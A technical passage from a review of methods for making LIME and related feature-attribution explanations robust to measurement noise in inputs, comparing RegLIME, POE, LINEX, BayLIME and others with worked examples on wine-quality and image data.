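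Most errors-in-variables methods try to undo attenuation. Hirshberg's *Least Squares with Error in Variables* (2021) describes the noise as adding an implicit Tikhonov penalty to the fit, and the usual correction as estimating that penalty and subtracting it. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) builds such a correction into ridge regression, so that the ridge penalty applies to the true coefficient rather than the attenuated one. Total least squares, an older method that allows for errors in both inputs and outputs, also works by subtraction. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) cites Golub and Van Loan's description of it as a kind of reverse ridge regression.

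RegLIME deliberately introduces attenuation bias rather than correcting it. An ordinary LIME surrogate has no attenuation to correct, because the software generates the neighbours with exactly known values. Deliberate attenuation makes sense only if someone can use the attenuated weight to answer a question they have.

*Causal Dantzig* (2017) points out that the smaller coefficient is the best linear prediction of the outcome from the noisy measurement, so someone who only wants to predict can ignore the attenuation. Similarly, in LIME with λ = P, the suppressed weight of 1.5 is the right one for estimating, from a noisy reading, what the predictor would have returned for the true value, provided that true values are spread around the input in the same way as the neighbours. But the predictor receives the noisy reading, not the true value, and its output changes by 3 for each unit of that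 reading, so 3 is the correct weight for explaining why this wine got its score.

A predictor trained on noisy data may also have discounted the noise already. Suppose that wine quality rises by 6 points per unit of true alcohol content, and that the true contents and the instrument's errors each have a variance of 1. A linear predictor trained on the readings learns a slope of 3. The readings have a variance of 2, and if the neighbours have the same variance, RegLIME would cut the slope to 3 × 2/(2 + 1) = 2, even though 3 is both the predictor's actual slope and the best slope for such readings. The penalty is easier to justify when the predictor learned from good measurements and now receives poor ones.

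### Where the suppressed attribution goes

Wang and colleagues state that their method conserves the total attribution, so that other features gain what the noisy ones lose. The two-feature example can be used to check this because its predictor is known exactly. In that example, whether any weight moves to x₂ depends on how well x₂ predicts x₁ among the neighbours. The weight on x₂ rises by the amount the weight on x₁ falls, multiplied by the slope from a regression of x₁ on x₂ over the neighbours.

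With an intercept and independent neighbours, that slope is zero. The first weight falls to 1.5, the second stays at 1, and nothing moves.

Without an intercept, the regression of x₁ on x₂ must pass through the origin. Because the neighbours are centred on (1, 1), the fitted slope is positive, at 1/2, even though x₁ and x₂ are independent. The first weight falls by 1.2, from 3 to 1.8, and the second rises by half as much, from 1 to 1.6.

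With the intercept restored and a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and x₂ across the neighbours, only 0.36 of the variance of x₁ is left once x₂ is known. The weight on x₁ therefore falls from 3 to 3 × 0.36/1.36, or about 0.79. The weight on x₂ gains 0.8 of that loss and reaches about 2.76, although the predictor's true slope on x₂ is still 1.

| Surrogate | Weights | Intercept | Total attribution at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | R² on its neighbours |
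|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3, 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Penalty, intercept, independent neighbours | 1.5, 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Penalty, no intercept, independent neighbours | 1.8, 1.6 | none | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.78 |
| Penalty, intercept, correlation 0.8 | 0.79, 2.76 | 0.44 | 3.56 | 4 | 0.88 |

The attributions no longer sum to 4 in any of the three penalised surrogates. When there is an intercept, it makes up the difference, so the intercept and attributions together still sum to 4, but only because the neighbours are centred on the explained point, which is not the standard package's default. If the neighbours in the second row were centred on (0, 0), the intercept would be 0 and the surrogate's output at (1, 1) would be 2.5, compared with the predictor's 4.

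The statement is most accurate for a surrogate without an intercept when the input is far from zero. At the point (3, 3), with everything else as in the third row, the weights are about 1.97 and 1.93 and the total attribution is 11.7 out of 12. But the weights of such a surrogate depend on where zero lies, so the same temperature would get different explanations in kelvin and in degrees Celsius. To guarantee conservation, a user can drop the intercept and require the attributions to add up to the predictor's output. At (1, 1) this gives weights of (2, 2).

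The last row of the table is the most worrying because it has both the highest fidelity of the three penalised surrogates and the most misleading weight. When x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, overstating one weight makes up for understating the other, so R² barely drops. On neighbours where the two features vary independently with the same variance, the same weights have an R² of only 0.20. A user who relies on correlated neighbours should therefore also check the surrogate on neighbours that change one feature at a time.

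The penalty can also flip the sign of a weight. If the predictor were 3x₁ − x₂, the same penalty and correlation would give x₂ a weight of about +0.76, although raising x₂ lowers the predictor's output.

The choice of neighbours involves a trade-off. The standard package draws each feature independently, and the features stay uncorrelated after the neighbours are weighted by closeness. With continuous features and an intercept, attribution therefore doesn't move from one feature to another, apart from small effects of random sampling. Neighbours that follow the correlations in the data avoid impossible wines, but they let attribution move from a noisy feature to an exact one.

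In the wine example of Wang and colleagues, the attributions of the two noisy features fell by 0.5 in total, while those of the other three rose by 0.8. The overall total rose by 13%, from 2.3 to 2.6, so it was roughly conserved at best. With independent neighbours, an intercept and the same random draws, the penalty would not have changed the attributions of the three well-measured features, so something else must have, most likely correlated neighbours or a missing intercept. Dropping the ridge term could have increased their weights slightly, but it would not explain why the pH attribution shrank.

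Either way, part of the longer sulphur dioxide bar may now represent alcohol.

### What the user has to supply

The method needs a σ for every feature. It can come from repeated measurements of the same sample, a calibration record or the manufacturer's specification. Many specifications give an interval instead. If the errors are normal, σ is about half the width of a 90% interval divided by 1.64.

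The penalty uses the square of σ, which magnifies mistakes in σ. If the user in the first version of the example took σ to be 2 instead of 1, the first weight would be 0.6 instead of 1.5. An error that multiplies every σ by the same factor does less harm, since a different λ can offset it. The user mainly has to get right how noisy the features are relative to each other.

An instrument that always reads half a point too high shifts the attribution without adding to its variance, so it needs recalibration rather than a penalty. If the error grows with the reading, as it does for many instruments, the σ at the explained input is a reasonable choice, but matching noise injection exactly requires averaging σ² over the neighbours, using their closeness weights.

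The units have to match those of the surrogate. The standard package fits its surrogate to features in standard-deviation units, so σ must be in those units too. If sulphur dioxide has a standard deviation of 30 milligrams per litre across the training wines and the instrument's σ is 3, the right entry is 0.1. Entering 3 would make the penalty on that feature 900 times too large. (These figures are made up.)

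The LIME package has no option for a noise penalty, but its documentation describes a setting called model_regressor, which replaces the default ridge fit with one of the user's own. The replacement has to accept closeness weights and return coefficients, which the solution above does in a few lines. Two other settings need attention:

- The user must turn off discretize_continuous, which otherwise cuts every continuous feature into bins.
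- The user should set feature_selection to "none". Otherwise the package may pick a subset of the features first, without regard to their noise, and the list of σ values may no longer line up with the columns.

The method does not directly apply to present-or-absent features. For a binned feature, an error in the reading either leaves the feature unchanged or switches it off. The nearest equivalent of σ² is q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the true value lies in another bin. If an alcohol reading is 0.3 points from one edge of its bin and far from the other, and σ is 0.6, then q is about 0.31 and q(1 − q) is about 0.21. But this error can only remove the feature from the explained input, so its mean is not zero and the equivalence with noise injection fails. For image patches, camera noise changes the pixels in a patch, and so the predictor's output, but the patch is still present.

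### Later work

The noise penalty seems to have had few direct successors. The LIME variants that Knab and colleagues catalogue change other parts of the procedure. LIME-SUP and LORE replace the linear surrogate with trees, K-LIME uses a generalised linear model, and another variant uses a survival model. UnRAvEL-LIME and BMB-LIME use uncertainty to choose or diversify the neighbours. Sig-LIME looks more similar to the noise penalty because it adds random noise when it samples segments of a time series. But this widens the neighbourhood and does not shrink the weights, unless the surrogate's targets come from the segments before the noise is added.

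Work on other explanation methods has a similar gap. Chiaburu and colleagues measure how input noise propagates to an explanation but do not try to reduce it. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reduces noise in integrated gradients, a method that adds up a neural network's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the explained one. It reweights the parts of the path to suppress noise while preserving the network's genuine sensitivity. This noise comes from the network's irregular gradients, and the method does not account for an instrument's σ.

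## Penalising differences between the explanations of nearby inputs

The noise penalty shrinks the weight on a noisy feature even if every plausible value of that feature would give the same weight. An alternative is to explain several noisy copies of the input together and penalise differences between their weights.

### Fitting several noisy copies together

Take M noisy copies of the input. Let s_m be the list of weights that LIME fits around copy m without a penalty, or the predictor's slopes there if the user can compute them. Let w_m be the list of weights to report for that copy. The user chooses all the w_m at once to minimise

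(1/M) Σ ‖w_m − s_m‖² + μ · (1/M) Σ ‖w_m − w̄‖²

Both sums run over the copies, and w̄ is the average of the reported weights. The first term is the squared slope error, the second is the spread of the weights, and μ sets how much the spread counts. Setting the derivative with respect to w_m to zero gives

(w_m − s_m) + μ(w_m − w̄) = 0

Averaged over the copies, the second part vanishes, so w̄ equals the average local slope s̄. Then

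w_m = (s_m + μs̄) / (1 + μ)

Each weight's distance from the average shrinks by a factor of 1 + μ. If the local slopes have variance V, the reported weights have variance V/(1 + μ)², and the average squared slope error rises from zero to (μ/(1 + μ))²V.

Suppose the predictor is f = x² and the copies are at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The slopes are 1, 2 and 3, with a variance of 2/3. Setting μ = 1 changes the slopes to 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which reduces the variance to 1/6 but raises the mean squared slope error from 0 to 1/6.

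The standard deviation of the weights and the root-mean-square slope error always add up to √V, so when one falls, the other rises by the same amount. Squaring them obscures this when μ is small. At μ = 0.1, the variance falls by 17%, while the squared error is only 0.8% of V.

An error in a slope also reduces fidelity. If the features are uncorrelated among the neighbours and the intercept adjusts, an error in one feature's slope raises the surrogate's average squared error by the square of that slope error times the feature's variance among the neighbours.

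This penalty doesn't reduce fidelity for a linear predictor. For example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ has slopes of 3 and 1 at every copy of an input, so V is zero and the weights stay exact for any μ, whereas the noise penalty cut the first weight to 1.5. The next table compares the two penalties on f = x², with the noise penalty strong enough to halve every weight.

| Penalty | Weights at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | Variance of weights | Squared slope error | Variance of attributions |
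|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.72 |
| On the spread, μ = 1 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| On the spread, very large μ | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Noise penalty | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.68 |

When the variance of the weights is reduced to 0.17, the noise penalty causes seven times as much squared slope error as the spread penalty. The noise penalty does better on the attributions because it also shrinks the part of their variance that comes from multiplying a weight by a noisy reading. The spread penalty does not change that part, however large μ is.

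The penalty can even make attributions less stable. In the wine example where the weight on alcohol falls by 1 for each extra point of alcohol, the attribution had a variance of 0.81, because the falling weight partly offset the rising reading. With μ = 1, the weight falls by only 0.5 per point and the variance rises to (2.5 − 0.5)² × 0.36 = 1.44. With a very large μ, the variance reaches 2.25. A user who displays attributions could penalise their spread instead, but then explanations of even a linear predictor lose fidelity, because its attributions should change with the reading.

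Another limitation is that the penalty stabilises the weights only among copies that the user fits together. Suppose the inspector measures again, gets 1.5 instead of 1, and repeats the whole fit with copies centred on the new reading. For f = x², the average slope over those copies is 3, the same as the local slope at 1.5, so the inspector sees a weight of 3, as without the penalty. To keep the weights stable between readings, the user can fit one fixed set of inputs that covers the plausible range and look up each reading in it. A reading of 1.5 then gets a weight of 2.5. Recentred copies do help when the predictor's slope fluctuates within the range of the noise, because the average slope then varies less than the local one. At very large μ, fitting recentred copies amounts to SmoothGrad, which reports the average slope over noisy copies.

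The same idea works with LIME's own loss in place of the slope error. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020) sum the LIME losses of all the inputs in a dataset and add a penalty of β times the distance between the weights of linked inputs. At β = 0 each input gets its own LIME explanation, and at a high β the whole dataset shares one. They proved that raising β never moves two linked explanations further apart. Because they don't square the distances, linked explanations can become identical at a finite β. In the f = x² example, with the squared slope errors summed and 1 linked to 2 and 2 to 3, all three weights become exactly 2 at β = 2.

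On five public datasets, their feature ranking agreed better with a random forest's own ranking than the ranking from separate LIME explanations did. The rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.53 for car fuel consumption and from 0.66 to 0.69 for home-equity credit. They used only ten neighbours per input, so some of the gain may come from pooling, which lowers sampling variance. They linked inputs with similar predictions rather than similar readings. To deal with input noise, a user would instead link the noisy copies of one input.

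### Property Optimized Explanations

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) generalises the joint fit with a method called Property Optimized Explanations (POE), which assigns a loss to each property a user might want and minimises a weighted sum of the losses. The paper justifies the adjustable weights with studies in which faithful explanations helped people audit a model and stable ones helped them reason about what-if questions.

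In the next table, w_n is the explanation of input x_n, and ∇f(x_n) is the predictor's gradient at x_n. S measures how similar two inputs are, and T measures how similar two features are. The method sums each loss over all inputs.

| Property | Loss for input n |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to slopes | ‖w_n − ∇f(x_n)‖² |
| Faithfulness to outputs | (w_n·x_n − f(x_n))² |
| Stability on average | Σ S(x_n, x_k)‖w_n − w_k‖², over the other inputs k |
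| Stability at worst | the largest ‖w_n − w_k‖² over the other inputs k |
| Smoothness across features | Σ T(i, j)(w_ni − w_nj)², over pairs of features |
| Complexity | the sum of the absolute weights |

When S is 1 for every pair, the average stability loss over N inputs is 2N times the sum of squared distances from the average explanation. POE with slope matching and this loss is then the joint fit above, with μ equal to 2N times the ratio of the two mixture weights. Because of the factor of N, a user who keeps the same mixture weights when going from a hundred inputs to ten thousand makes the penalty a hundred times stronger, unless the software averages the losses.

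If the user knows in advance which inputs need explaining, the slope, average stability and smoothness losses give a quadratic function, which standard quadratic programming solvers can minimise. The worst-case stability loss adds quadratic constraints, and the complexity loss adds linear ones.

When inputs arrive one at a time, the method needs an explanation for every possible input, because each explanation has to agree with its neighbours, which have to agree with theirs. Tadesse and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs correlate. They treat the predictor's slopes at a sample of points as noisy measurements of an unknown explanation function, and choose the most probable function. They proved that this function approaches the best explanation function as the sample grows, provided that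 S is the negative inverse of the kernel. In their tests, including one on a large image classifier, the total loss approached that of the fixed-input solution exponentially fast as they added points.

The main experiments compare POE with LIME, SmoothGrad and two methods that balance several properties. AGG takes a weighted average of existing explanations, and MOFAE uses a genetic algorithm to search for good compromises. The predictors were eight formulas in three variables: a sum of cubes, cubes with interactions, a sum of sines, four sine functions with irregular periods, and a sum of exponentials. The inputs lay on a grid from −5 to 5 in each variable, and S was 1 for every pair.

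For most of the functions, only POE covered the whole range of best compromises between slope matching and average stability. AGG could do no better than the explanations it combined, and MOFAE often missed large parts of the range. LIME and SmoothGrad had only one setting to adjust, the neighbourhood size δ, and changing it could make the explanations both less faithful and less stable, as it did for the exponentials and one of the irregular sines. For the cubes, a larger δ made SmoothGrad less faithful and had no effect on its stability.

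SmoothGrad's failures follow from how averaging over noise changes the slope. The slope of x³ is 3x², and its average over normal noise with standard deviation δ is 3x² + 3δ². Every explanation is therefore wrong by 3δ², and the differences between explanations stay the same. The slope of eˣ is eˣ, and averaging multiplies it by e^(δ²/2). At δ = 1, every slope is 65% too large and the squared differences between explanations are 2.7 times what they were. For a sine, however, averaging multiplies the slopes by e^(−δ²/2), so increasing δ makes the explanations more stable but less faithful.

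LIME's results are probably also due to the lack of an intercept in the formula that Tadesse and colleagues give for it. Without an intercept, the weights have to reproduce the level of the output as well as its slope. For eˣ at x = 3, the weight approaches e³/3, or about 6.7, as the neighbourhood shrinks, although the slope is 20.1. Standard LIME fits an intercept and would do better on this test.

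POE's lead is also partly built in, because the comparison scores each method on the losses that POE minimises. And with S = 1, two inputs at opposite corners of the grid count as much as two neighbouring ones, so the score measures how uniform the explanations are overall, not how they respond to a small error. For input noise, S should be high only for inputs that could be readings of the same true value. One natural choice is

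S(x, x′) = exp(−Σ (x_j − x′_j)² / 4σ_j²)

because the difference between two independent readings of feature j has variance 2σ_j².

Tadesse and colleagues report that on a small problem POE takes 0.00 seconds per setting, after rounding, compared with 0.13 for LIME, 0.39 for SmoothGrad, 33 for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. They list scaling to large inputs, such as images, as a limitation. POE also needs the predictor's slopes, so a user who can only query the predictor would have to use LIME weights instead and accept their sampling variance.

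### LINEX: keeping only what the environments agree on

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduced LINEX, which looks for weights on which several sets of neighbours, called environments, agree. It uses a game between the environments instead of a penalty on disagreement. Each environment has its own list of weights, which must stay between −γ and γ, and the surrogate's weights are the sum of these lists. The method adjusts each environment's list in turn so that the sum fits that environment's neighbours as well as possible.

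Suppose a feature's best weight is 3 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and γ = 3 limits each environment's share to between −3 and 3. The first environment raises its share and the second lowers its own until the first reaches 3. The second then settles at −2, so the shares sum to 1. If the second environment's best weight is −1 instead, its share would have to be −4 to reach that sum, but it stops at −3 and the shares sum to 0.

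Dhurandhar and colleagues proved that, for two environments with independent features and a loose enough limit on the total size of the weights, LINEX returns the smaller in magnitude of a feature's two best weights if they have the same sign, and zero if they have opposite signs. With an odd number of environments, it returns the median. In a two-feature test, fitting each set of neighbours separately gave the first feature weights of −0.033 and 0.084, and the second 0.098 and 0.102. A single fit to both sets gave weights of 0.029 for the first feature and 0.095 for the second, while LINEX gave 0 and 0.093.

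In the main experiments, the two environments were random resamples of a single neighbourhood, so the disagreement between them reflected sampling variance. A user could target input noise by building each environment around a different noisy copy of the input. For f = x² with copies at 0.5 and 1.5, LINEX would then return 1, and with a third copy at 1 it would return 2. For a wine with about 14% alcohol, where the predicted score peaks, copies on either side of the peak would give alcohol a weight of zero, so the inspector would not learn that the score falls in both directions.

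On a dataset of iris flowers, LINEX cut the total absolute difference between the explanations of similar flowers from LIME's 0.319 to 0.044. Averaging the LIME weights of the two environments gave 0.143. The average gap between predictor and surrogate at the explained input fell only from 0.015 to 0.013. However, LIME had only ten neighbours per flower, and more neighbours would probably have removed much of its instability. Choosing the smaller weight also reduces absolute differences by shrinking all the weights. Shrinkage would not improve a score such as the local regularity in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which averages the cosine similarity between the explanations of nearby inputs. It would not improve sign agreement either, so LINEX's gain on that measure is more convincing. Sign agreement rose from 0.65 to 0.80, where 1 means that all signs match.

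LINEX lost fidelity on images of clothing. MeLIME, a LIME variant that generates realistic neighbours, missed the predicted probability by 0.001 on average, while LINEX with the same kind of neighbours missed it by 0.100. The errors were closer when the probability was predicted using an explanation made for a similar image, at 0.277 for MeLIME and 0.304 for LINEX. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the tension is between fidelity at the explained point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood, rather than strictly between stability and fidelity. The clothing results only partly fit that description, because LINEX was much less faithful than MeLIME at the explained point but no more faithful on the neighbours.

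As another test of faithfulness, Dhurandhar and colleagues covered the pixels with the largest weights and reran the predictor. Covering LINEX's pixels changed the predictions more than covering MeLIME's. The exceptions were images close to the boundary between two classes. In six such cases, covering the top 15% of MeLIME's pixels changed the predicted class, for example from sneaker to sandal, but covering LINEX's did not. Dhurandhar and colleagues call these failures rare, but they are a serious concern for noisy inputs, because a measurement error is most likely to change a decision near a boundary, where LINEX may drop the features that decide it.

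LINEX needs no more predictor calls than LIME but takes about 2.5 times as long. In a trial at a financial institution, experts found that its weights made sense, especially their signs, for 913 of 1,000 invoices that a model had classified as fraudulent.

### BayLIME: pulling weights towards a prior

The joint fit pulls the weights towards their own average. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, pull them towards a value that the user supplies. Their method differs from BayesLIME, which centres its prior on zero. For one feature in standard-deviation units and neighbours with equal closeness weights, the BayLIME weight is

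(k·p + n·s) / (k + n)

where s is the weight LIME would fit to the n neighbours, p is the prior weight, and k is the number of neighbours that the prior is worth. With μ = k/n, this is the solution of the joint fit with p in place of s̄. If every noisy copy has the same prior, the variance of the weights is again V/(1 + μ)², and the squared slope error is

(μ/(1 + μ))² · (V + (p − s̄)²)

For f = x² with μ = 1, a prior of 2 gives an error of 1/6. A prior of 0 gives 7/6, the same as the noise penalty in the table above, which also pulls weights towards zero. A prior of 5 gives 2.4, though the weights are just as stable as with the other two priors. Zhao and colleagues warn that a poor prior can produce explanations that are "consistently and robustly bad".

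A fixed prior addresses the inconsistency between repeated LIME explanations of the same input, because the prior stays the same from run to run. In one approach, Zhao and colleagues used the average LIME explanation of similar inputs as the prior, and the number of those inputs determined k.

The method was designed for sampling variance, however, so its formula gives the prior less weight as the number of neighbours grows. With k = 200 and 5,000 neighbours, the prior contributes only about 4% of the result. That makes sense for a prior meant to compensate for too few neighbours, but extra neighbours don't correct an error in the reading. A user concerned with input noise should raise k in proportion to n, so that μ stays the same.

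Zhao and colleagues explained each house-price prediction 200 times and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. LIME's rankings agreed very poorly when it used fewer than about 200 neighbours. Giving BayLIME an informative prior improved the agreement, and a stronger prior improved it further. Priors also made the explanations less sensitive to the kernel width. With no prior information, BayLIME did no better than LIME on either test.

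A good prior can also improve faithfulness. For image classifiers, Zhao and colleagues took priors from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients. They removed or restored the highest-ranked image regions and tracked the predicted probability. With 100 to 400 neighbours, BayLIME did better than LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM alone.

Another test of BayLIME used two networks with backdoors, which misclassify any image that contains a small trigger pattern. The prior came from a tool that estimates where the trigger is. On 500 images, the overlap between the highlighted area and the true trigger rose from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME for one network, and from 0.599 to 0.637 for the other. The tool's own estimates scored 0 and 0.150. Even a weak prior helped slightly, presumably because it contained information about the network that the neighbours lacked. An average over noisy copies adds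 no outside information, so it is unlikely to give the same gain.

### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reduces the variation in explanations of neural networks by spreading credit more evenly among the features. At each step along the path from baseline to input, the method divides the change in output among the features, giving feature i a share of

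exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ exp(g_j²/τ)

where g_i is the network's slope for that feature and the sum runs over all features. A larger temperature τ makes the shares more equal. When the input changes slightly, the attributions change partly because the output changes along the path and partly because the shares do. The paper proves that, for small changes, the bound on the second part falls in proportion to 1/τ, while the bound on the first does not depend on τ. As τ grows, though, the features become hard to tell apart, and the experiments settled on τ = 3.

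On the image classifier ViT-Base, the largest change in the explanation under small perturbations was about 30 times smaller than with the best competing method. Relative to the size of the explanation, it was only 1.4 times smaller (4.9, against 7.1 for the best competitor). Much of the absolute gain therefore reflects smaller attributions. Fidelity was about the same as for the strongest competitors, but the fidelity scores used only the ranking of the pixels, so a change in scale would not have affected them.

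## Choosing the penalty strength and measuring the loss of fidelity

Before choosing a penalty strength λ, the user has to decide whether the surrogate should match the predictor's output at the recorded input or at the noisy input. The two choices lead to opposite advice about λ.

### Two targets for the surrogate

Wang and colleagues choose f(x), the predictor's output at the recorded input. Their expected faithfulness distance is the average squared gap between f(x) and the surrogate's output at noisy copies of that input:

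E[(f(x) − g(x + ε))²] = (f(x) − g(x))² + Σ w_j²σ_j²

The right-hand side, which also appears in the derivation of the penalty, holds when the errors are independent and the surrogate stays fixed while the reading changes. Despite the name, a larger distance means a less faithful surrogate.

The alternative target is f(x + ε), the predictor's output for the noisy copy. The average of (f(x + ε) − g(x + ε))² is ordinary fidelity, measured over the readings the instrument could plausibly produce. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) call this kind of average neighbourhood fidelity, and they call the squared gap at the explained input alone point fidelity. They mention an earlier argument that point fidelity can mislead because it does not test the surrogate anywhere else. R² rescales neighbourhood fidelity by the variance of the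 predictor's outputs.

Suppose the inspector measures the same wine again and gets a different alcohol reading. The distance shows how far the surrogate's output for the new reading would be from the network's original score, while R² shows how well the surrogate would track the network's score for the new reading. To find out why a bottle got its score, the inspector needs a surrogate with a high R², because the reason lies in how the network responds to its inputs. A low distance matters to someone who wants an explanation of the original score that will still hold if the wine is measured again.

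The measures diverge in the two-feature example from the section on the noise penalty, where f = 3x₁ + x₂ and only x₁ is noisy. The figures are for the version with an intercept and independent neighbours centred on the explained point, (1, 1).

| λ | Weight on x₁ | R² | Average squared gap to f(x) | Average squared gap to f(x + ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.964 | 5.76 | 0.36 |
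| 1 | 1.5 | 0.775 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.424 | 0.36 | 5.76 |

The fourth column, the expected faithfulness distance, equals w₁², and the last column equals (3 − w₁)², so one falls as the other rises. At λ = 4 the distance is 96% lower than without a penalty, but the surrogate's slope is a fifth of the predictor's true slope.

As λ grows further, the distance goes to zero and R² goes to 0.1, the share of the predictor's variance that comes from the exact feature. If both features were noisy, R² would also go to zero. The surrogate would then be a constant equal to f(x), with a distance of zero, but it would explain nothing. Anyone who reports the distance should therefore also report R².

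### Choosing λ by the distance alone

Wang and colleagues suggest choosing λ either by personal preference or by the expected faithfulness distance. With an intercept and centred neighbours, the second method has no stopping point because the distance always improves. Two common changes to the set-up produce a stopping point, but not for a good reason. The next table gives the distance for the same predictor and noise.

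| λ | Intercept, neighbours centred on (1, 1) | No intercept, neighbours centred on (1, 1) | Intercept, neighbours centred on (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 5.76 | 6.66 | 6.12 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 3.60 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1.86 | 6.12 |
| Very large | 0 | 2.25 | 9 |

Without an intercept, shrinking the weight on x₁ pulls the surrogate's output at the explained point below 4, and this misfit eventually outweighs the gain in stability. The distance is smallest (1.80) at λ = 6, where the weight on x₁ is 0.6 and R² is only 0.14. The surrogate that minimises the distance therefore barely describes the predictor.

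The last column corresponds to the standard package's default, in which the neighbours centre on the average of the training data. Here the best λ is 1, which leaves R² at 0.775. That looks more reasonable, but the best λ depends on how far the reading lies from the average. It would be 4 for a noisy reading half a standard deviation away and 1/9 for a reading three standard deviations away. The predictor and the instrument are the same in both cases, so I see no reason why one wine's explanation should keep 20% of the slope and the other's 90%.

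### The wine simulation

Wang and colleagues tested their method on the 1,599 red wines, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. They added noise to two of the five features, alcohol and volatile acidity, with σ at 0.3, 0.5 or 1 standard deviation, and drew 50 noisy copies of each test wine at each of the three levels.

For each wine, they compared RegLIME's expected faithfulness distance with F₀, which is ordinary LIME's squared gap (f(x) − g(x))² at the recorded input. RegLIME succeeded if its distance was lower. This test is demanding because RegLIME's distance includes the effect of noise and F₀ doesn't. Under noise, LIME's own distance is F₀ plus Σw_j²σ_j², which is never less than F₀.

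The appendix's proof of that inequality uses the overstated noise term ‖w‖²‖σ‖² from the section on the noise penalty. The inequality still holds, because the correct sum is never negative either. The mistake does not affect the simulation, since Wang and colleagues computed the distances from noisy copies rather than from the formula.

Suppose, for illustration, that LIME misses the network's score by 1 point, so F₀ = 1, and that noise raises its distance by 9, to 10. A RegLIME surrogate with a distance of 3 removes 70% of the error under noise but still fails the test. If LIME had missed by 2 points, F₀ would be 4 and the same surrogate would pass. In the two-feature example F₀ is zero, so no λ could pass.

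Unsurprisingly, then, the share of successes rose with F₀. Wang and colleagues suggest that regularisation has little room to improve an already faithful explanation. That is probably true, but F₀ is also the threshold RegLIME has to beat, and almost any alternative surrogate will beat a lenient threshold more often than a strict one. Even a surrogate with no weights and an intercept of f(x) would succeed on every wine where F₀ is above zero. The published chart also covers only the highest noise level, where the error in an alcohol reading is as large as the typical difference between wines.

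Wang and colleagues also varied λ and averaged the results over all the wines. The distance improved at first and got worse when λ became too large. (The appendix's text describes the distance as "increasing" before it gets worse, but the caption reports an improvement, so "increasing" presumably refers to faithfulness.) The attributions kept getting more stable even after the distance had started to get worse, so stability alone would not show a user when λ is too large.

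We would expect this rise in the distance from the last two columns of the table above, and the surrogate in Wang and colleagues' formula has no intercept. The simulation measures the accuracy and robustness of the network's predictions, the expected faithfulness distance and the stability of the attributions, but not the fit across the neighbourhood. It therefore supports the claim that a moderate penalty makes the surrogate's output more robust to noise, but doesn't show how much of the network's behaviour the surrogate still describes at the best λ.

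### The same λ has different effects with different kernels

As the section on the noise penalty showed, the effect of λ depends on the closeness weights. It can differ greatly between studies, so users cannot assume that a good λ from one study will work in the next.

For a wine with average readings, five continuous features and the standard package's 5,000 neighbours, a λ of about 1,700 halves the weight of a feature with σ = 1 in standard-deviation units. If the user halves the kernel width and keeps λ at 1,700, the penalty leaves only 12% of the feature's weight, because the narrower kernel cuts the total closeness weight to about a quarter and also reduces the feature's variance among the neighbours. With this kernel, a λ of about 230 halves the feature's weight.

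For images the effect can be enormous. *GLIME* rewrites the LIME loss so that closeness is part of how the method draws the neighbours and every neighbour counts equally. The penalty strength in the rewritten loss is λ/Z, where Z is the average closeness weight. For an image with d patches, each hidden at random with probability one half, and a kernel width of s,

Z = ((1 + e^(−1/s²)) / 2)^d

With 20 patches, Z is about 0.67 at a width of 5 and about one millionth at 0.25, LIME's default for images. The same λ is therefore about 700,000 times stronger at the default width. In the paper's example of a typical run of 1,000 neighbours, a neighbour with one hidden patch has a closeness weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with half its patches hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two random neighbours in 100,000 have at most one hidden patch, so most runs contain none. The fit term is then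 close to zero, so the penalty dominates and the explanation's weights end up near zero.

On 100 ImageNet photographs, with 2,048 neighbours each, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. The explanations were also unstable. At the default width, the top 20 patches from repeated runs had an overlap of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 neighbours. Removing the ridge term helped only a little, because too few neighbours had any closeness weight to determine the slopes.

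GLIME's remedy is to draw neighbours that are already close to the original image, which makes the penalty's effect much easier to predict. But its high stability at the smallest width (0.95 agreement between runs with only 128 neighbours) may come partly from ties among weights that are all close to zero. According to the paper's formula, the version equivalent to LIME keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/s²)), where s is the width. At a width of 0.25 and with 20 patches, only about one draw in 440,000 would hide any patch, so nearly every neighbour is the original image.

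The problem also occurs with tabular data. Gaudel and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest on a different wine dataset, with binning turned off. At a kernel width of 0.1, ordinary LIME gave every feature a weight of exactly zero, and changing the width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features. Their own method, *S-LIME*, is unrelated to the stopping rule of the same name described earlier.

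*OptiLIME* argues that LIME should have no ridge penalty. Ridge helps when the outputs in a regression contain random error, but the outputs LIME fits come straight from the predictor and contain none. On a toy predictor with one feature, the default ridge term badly distorted the surrogate, especially with narrow kernels. As regards fidelity to the predictor, the same argument applies to the noise penalty. Only error in the input can justify that penalty, so λ should be zero unless the user has evidence of such error.

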